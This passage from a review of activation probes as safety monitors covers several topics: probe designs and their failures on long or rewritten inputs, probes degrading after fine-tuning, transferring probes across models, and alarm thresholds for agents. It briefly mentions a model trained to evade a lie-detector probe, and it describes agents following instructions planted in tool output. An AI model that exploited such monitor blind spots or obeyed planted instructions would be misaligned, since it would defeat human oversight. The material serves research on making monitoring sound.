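| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
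| Sum of 20 highest token scores, one per fitted vector | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error combines nine tests. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed request, because almost all real traffic is harmless. The first probe therefore has an overall error of only 6.2%, even though it missed nearly every long request. These weights may suit a deployed system, but the overall figure alone doesn't reveal that failure.

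Training on long inputs fixed most of the attention probe's misses, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The hidden states didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. The window probe's overall error was almost as low after training only on short inputs and conversations.

The window probe combined tokens in a better way but still missed 26% of requests that developed over several turns of a conversation, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories, which its training data did not include. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn requests and 21% of the rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation takes both a suitable design and varied training data.

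They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. This lowered test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points across designs. By comparison, the best design had an error 3.9 points lower than the linear probe that averages over tokens. Attention probes did very well on public datasets with no shift between training and use, so an ordinary test would not have exposed their weakness on long inputs.

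### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks every input. In their main table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have slightly lower weighted errors than any probe trained only on short inputs. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's text that one of these probes outperforms all the language models.

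A probe and a language model can also work together. The system accepts an input if the probe's score $s$ is below a low threshold, flags it if $s$ is above a high one, and asks the language model about anything in between. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for every case. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the evidence for similar accuracy is stronger than the evidence for an improvement.

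They estimate that a combined system costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. If every input cost the same to check, passing 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much, so the lower figure may reflect inputs that were cheaper to check or different thresholds. The saving depends on how many doubtful inputs a system receives, and that number could rise if the inputs shift.

### When an update leaves the probe behind

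Companies often change a model after fitting a probe to it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much such changes affect probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B at six layers, with five probes for each combination of model, property and layer, then applied up to 12 kinds of update to each model without refitting the probes. Gemma lacked some of the updated versions, which left 2,520 comparisons.

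Duan tested two main types of update, quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation saves memory by storing the model's parameters, and sometimes its hidden states, with fewer digits. For fine-tuning, Duan used LoRA with the added weights kept separate, with the weights merged into the model, and on top of a quantised model (QLoRA). A large drop means a probe lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, and a failure means its AUROC fell below 0.70.

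| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, parameters only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, parameters and hidden states | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

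Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because it is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can rearrange the hidden states. Merging the added weights made almost no difference, so the harm from fine-tuning comes from the change in the weights rather than how the software applies them.

The frequency of large drops also depended on the property being probed, with 57% of comparisons affected for personal information but only 8% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the hidden states that this probe relied on. But fine-tuning on refusals hardly affected the refusal probes, so training a behaviour doesn't always disrupt a probe for it.

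The 2,520 comparisons are not independent, because they come from two models and a few fine-tuned versions, and the probes for one property share test examples. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages may differ for other models.

The drop in AUROC also understates the practical loss. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positives detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

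### Realignment without labels

New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still present, but along a different direction. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), and the original model gives a positive example the state (2, 0) and a negative one (−2, 0). If an update changes these states to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the frozen probe scores both as zero. Rotating the new states back by a quarter turn restores the scores of 2 and −2.

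One can find this rotation without knowing which example is positive. Duan ran the original and updated models on the same unlabelled texts, then fitted a map $A$ from the new hidden states to the old ones. The frozen probe then scores $Ah'$, where $h'$ is the new hidden state. If $A$ is a matrix,

$$w \cdot (Ah') = (A^{\top}w) \cdot h',$$

so the result is still a linear probe, with new weights $A^{\top}w$.

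In a separate test of 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A probe could count as repaired after regaining only half its lost AUROC, but recovery was typically almost complete. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing the texts correctly.

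The method requires access to both versions of the model, and verifying the repair afterwards requires some labelled examples. Training a model on a probe's score can change what the probe measures. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade such a reading.

### One probe for several models

Two separately trained models may have hidden states of different lengths, and even states of equal length needn't use the same directions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing a hidden state through its angles to the states of fixed example texts, called anchors. The angle between a state $h$ and an anchor's state $a$ is

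$$\arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot a}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert}\right).$$

Suppose one model's states for two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its state for a new text is (1, 1). The new text's state is at a 45-degree angle to each anchor's state. Another model might have the states (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) for the anchors and (0, 3, 3) for the new text. These states have three components instead of two, but the angles are again 45 degrees, so a probe that takes the two angles as input can be used on both models.

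Bakker and Louizos use 300 or 600 anchors and join the hidden states of all layers before computing the angles. Joining them also removes the need to match layers between models. They fit a probe to one model, freeze it and apply it to another. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models. For the last column, they chose the probe that transferred best among the other models, without using labels from the new model.

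| Property and dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Unsafe exchange, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe exchange, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

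On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the anchored probes' advantage over chance in each group of tasks. For the mathematics problems, they kept (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. Transfer alone doesn't show that a probe reads each model's own assessment, because a probe that relies on visible features of the text could also transfer.

Some probes failed when transferred to another model. On TruthfulQA, every transferred probe performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe fitted to that model did well. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probes for mathematical correctness scored about 0.53, compared with 0.79 for a probe fitted to the model itself. A developer without labels from the new model could not directly detect these failures.

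Anchors also helped after fine-tuning. On two Qwen models, Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 AUROC points, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.1 to 4.2. Each ordinary probe read only one layer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. Anchored probes restricted to one layer lost 6.5 to 13 points on the larger model, so combining layers probably accounts for much of the benefit.

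### Rare cases and false alarms

AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, but the usefulness of a probe's flags does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are positive, and a probe flags 90% of the positive cases and 5% of the others. It flags 90 of the 100 positive cases and 495 of the 9,900 negative ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of positive cases, $r$ the share of them that the probe detects and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

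$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. That requires raising the threshold, which usually lowers the detection rate too. A test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases hides this problem, because precision on it would be about 95% at the example's original detection and false-alarm rates.

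### Setting a threshold for an agent

A probe that takes many readings while an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) works on a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 5% at each reading and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten readings is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A person who reviews whole tasks would therefore see false alarms far more often than 5% of the time.

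Setting the threshold also requires enough data. If the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent negative cases, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^m$, which falls below 5% only when $m$ is at least 59. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, the same level of confidence requires at least 29 cases. Several attempts at one task don't count as independent cases.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied these ideas to four tests, setting each threshold on separate data and aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 10%. The predictors in the first two rows of the table combine hidden states with features of the visible text, and those in the last two use hidden states alone.

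| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal by the model | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Agent follows a planted instruction | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Browser agent fails its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

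In the third test, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B received tool output containing a planted instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow it. The table counts alarms over ten attempts at each case. Another version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit.

The excess of false alarms in that test is hard to explain by small samples. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so Gao attributes the excess to a mismatch between the two sets. The browser agent had only 23 independent negative cases for calibration, which was too few to support either limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

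Hidden states were still useful in some tests. With false alarms limited to 5%, adding hidden states to text features raised detection of high-stakes requests from 37.8% to 64.2%. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, so if 1% of inputs were high-stakes, about half of the flagged requests would be high-stakes. That estimate is rough, because the 0.7% probably reflects only two false alarms. Adding hidden states to the text features did not help with the planted instructions.

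Optimising for AUROC can lead to choosing the wrong monitor. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm limit it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% limit, and Gao had already seen the test results, so this is only an example of how AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm limit can disagree.

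The audit doesn't show how often monitors fail in general. Two of the four tests were retrospective, and the test with planted instructions had fewer positive cases than Gao had required in advance. Ten attempts per case is also a demanding condition that many real systems wouldn't face.

### A checklist for published results

1. Do the training examples separate the property from what usually accompanies it? Devbunova's detector of tests had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark.
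2. Do the test examples come from different topics or groups? Bürger and colleagues found features that tracked truth in statements about cities but failed on other topics.
3. Did the researchers choose the layer and other settings on separate data? Picking the best of 32 layers by test score can make even random labels look predictable.
4. Could the probe have memorised the labels? Hewitt and Liang's network with one hidden layer learned random tags almost as well as real ones.
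5. How well do the text and the model's output predict the same labels? On ConfabQA, a correctness probe that easily beat simple guessing was barely ahead of the best text baseline.
6. If the researchers claim that the model uses the property, did they intervene and include a control? When Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical dependency from BERT, removing random directions did nearly as much damage.
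7. Are there enough independent examples? With 135 groups of physics problems, a probe's apparent advantage over output entropy had an interval that included zero.
8. If the scores serve as probabilities, did anyone check them on the new kind of data? When Kadavath and colleagues applied their trivia classifier to the last words of passages, its probabilities were worse than a constant 0.5.
9. Does the test include the changes expected in use? Negation defeated the classifiers of Levinstein and Herrmann, and long inputs defeated the averaging probe for Gemini.
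10. Did the researchers test the probe on the current version of the model? Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43% to 54% of Duan's comparisons.
11. How many cases does the probe detect at a threshold fixed in advance, and how many of its flags would be right at the real share of positive cases? The probe in the worked example detected 90% of the positive cases, but only 15% of its flags were right.
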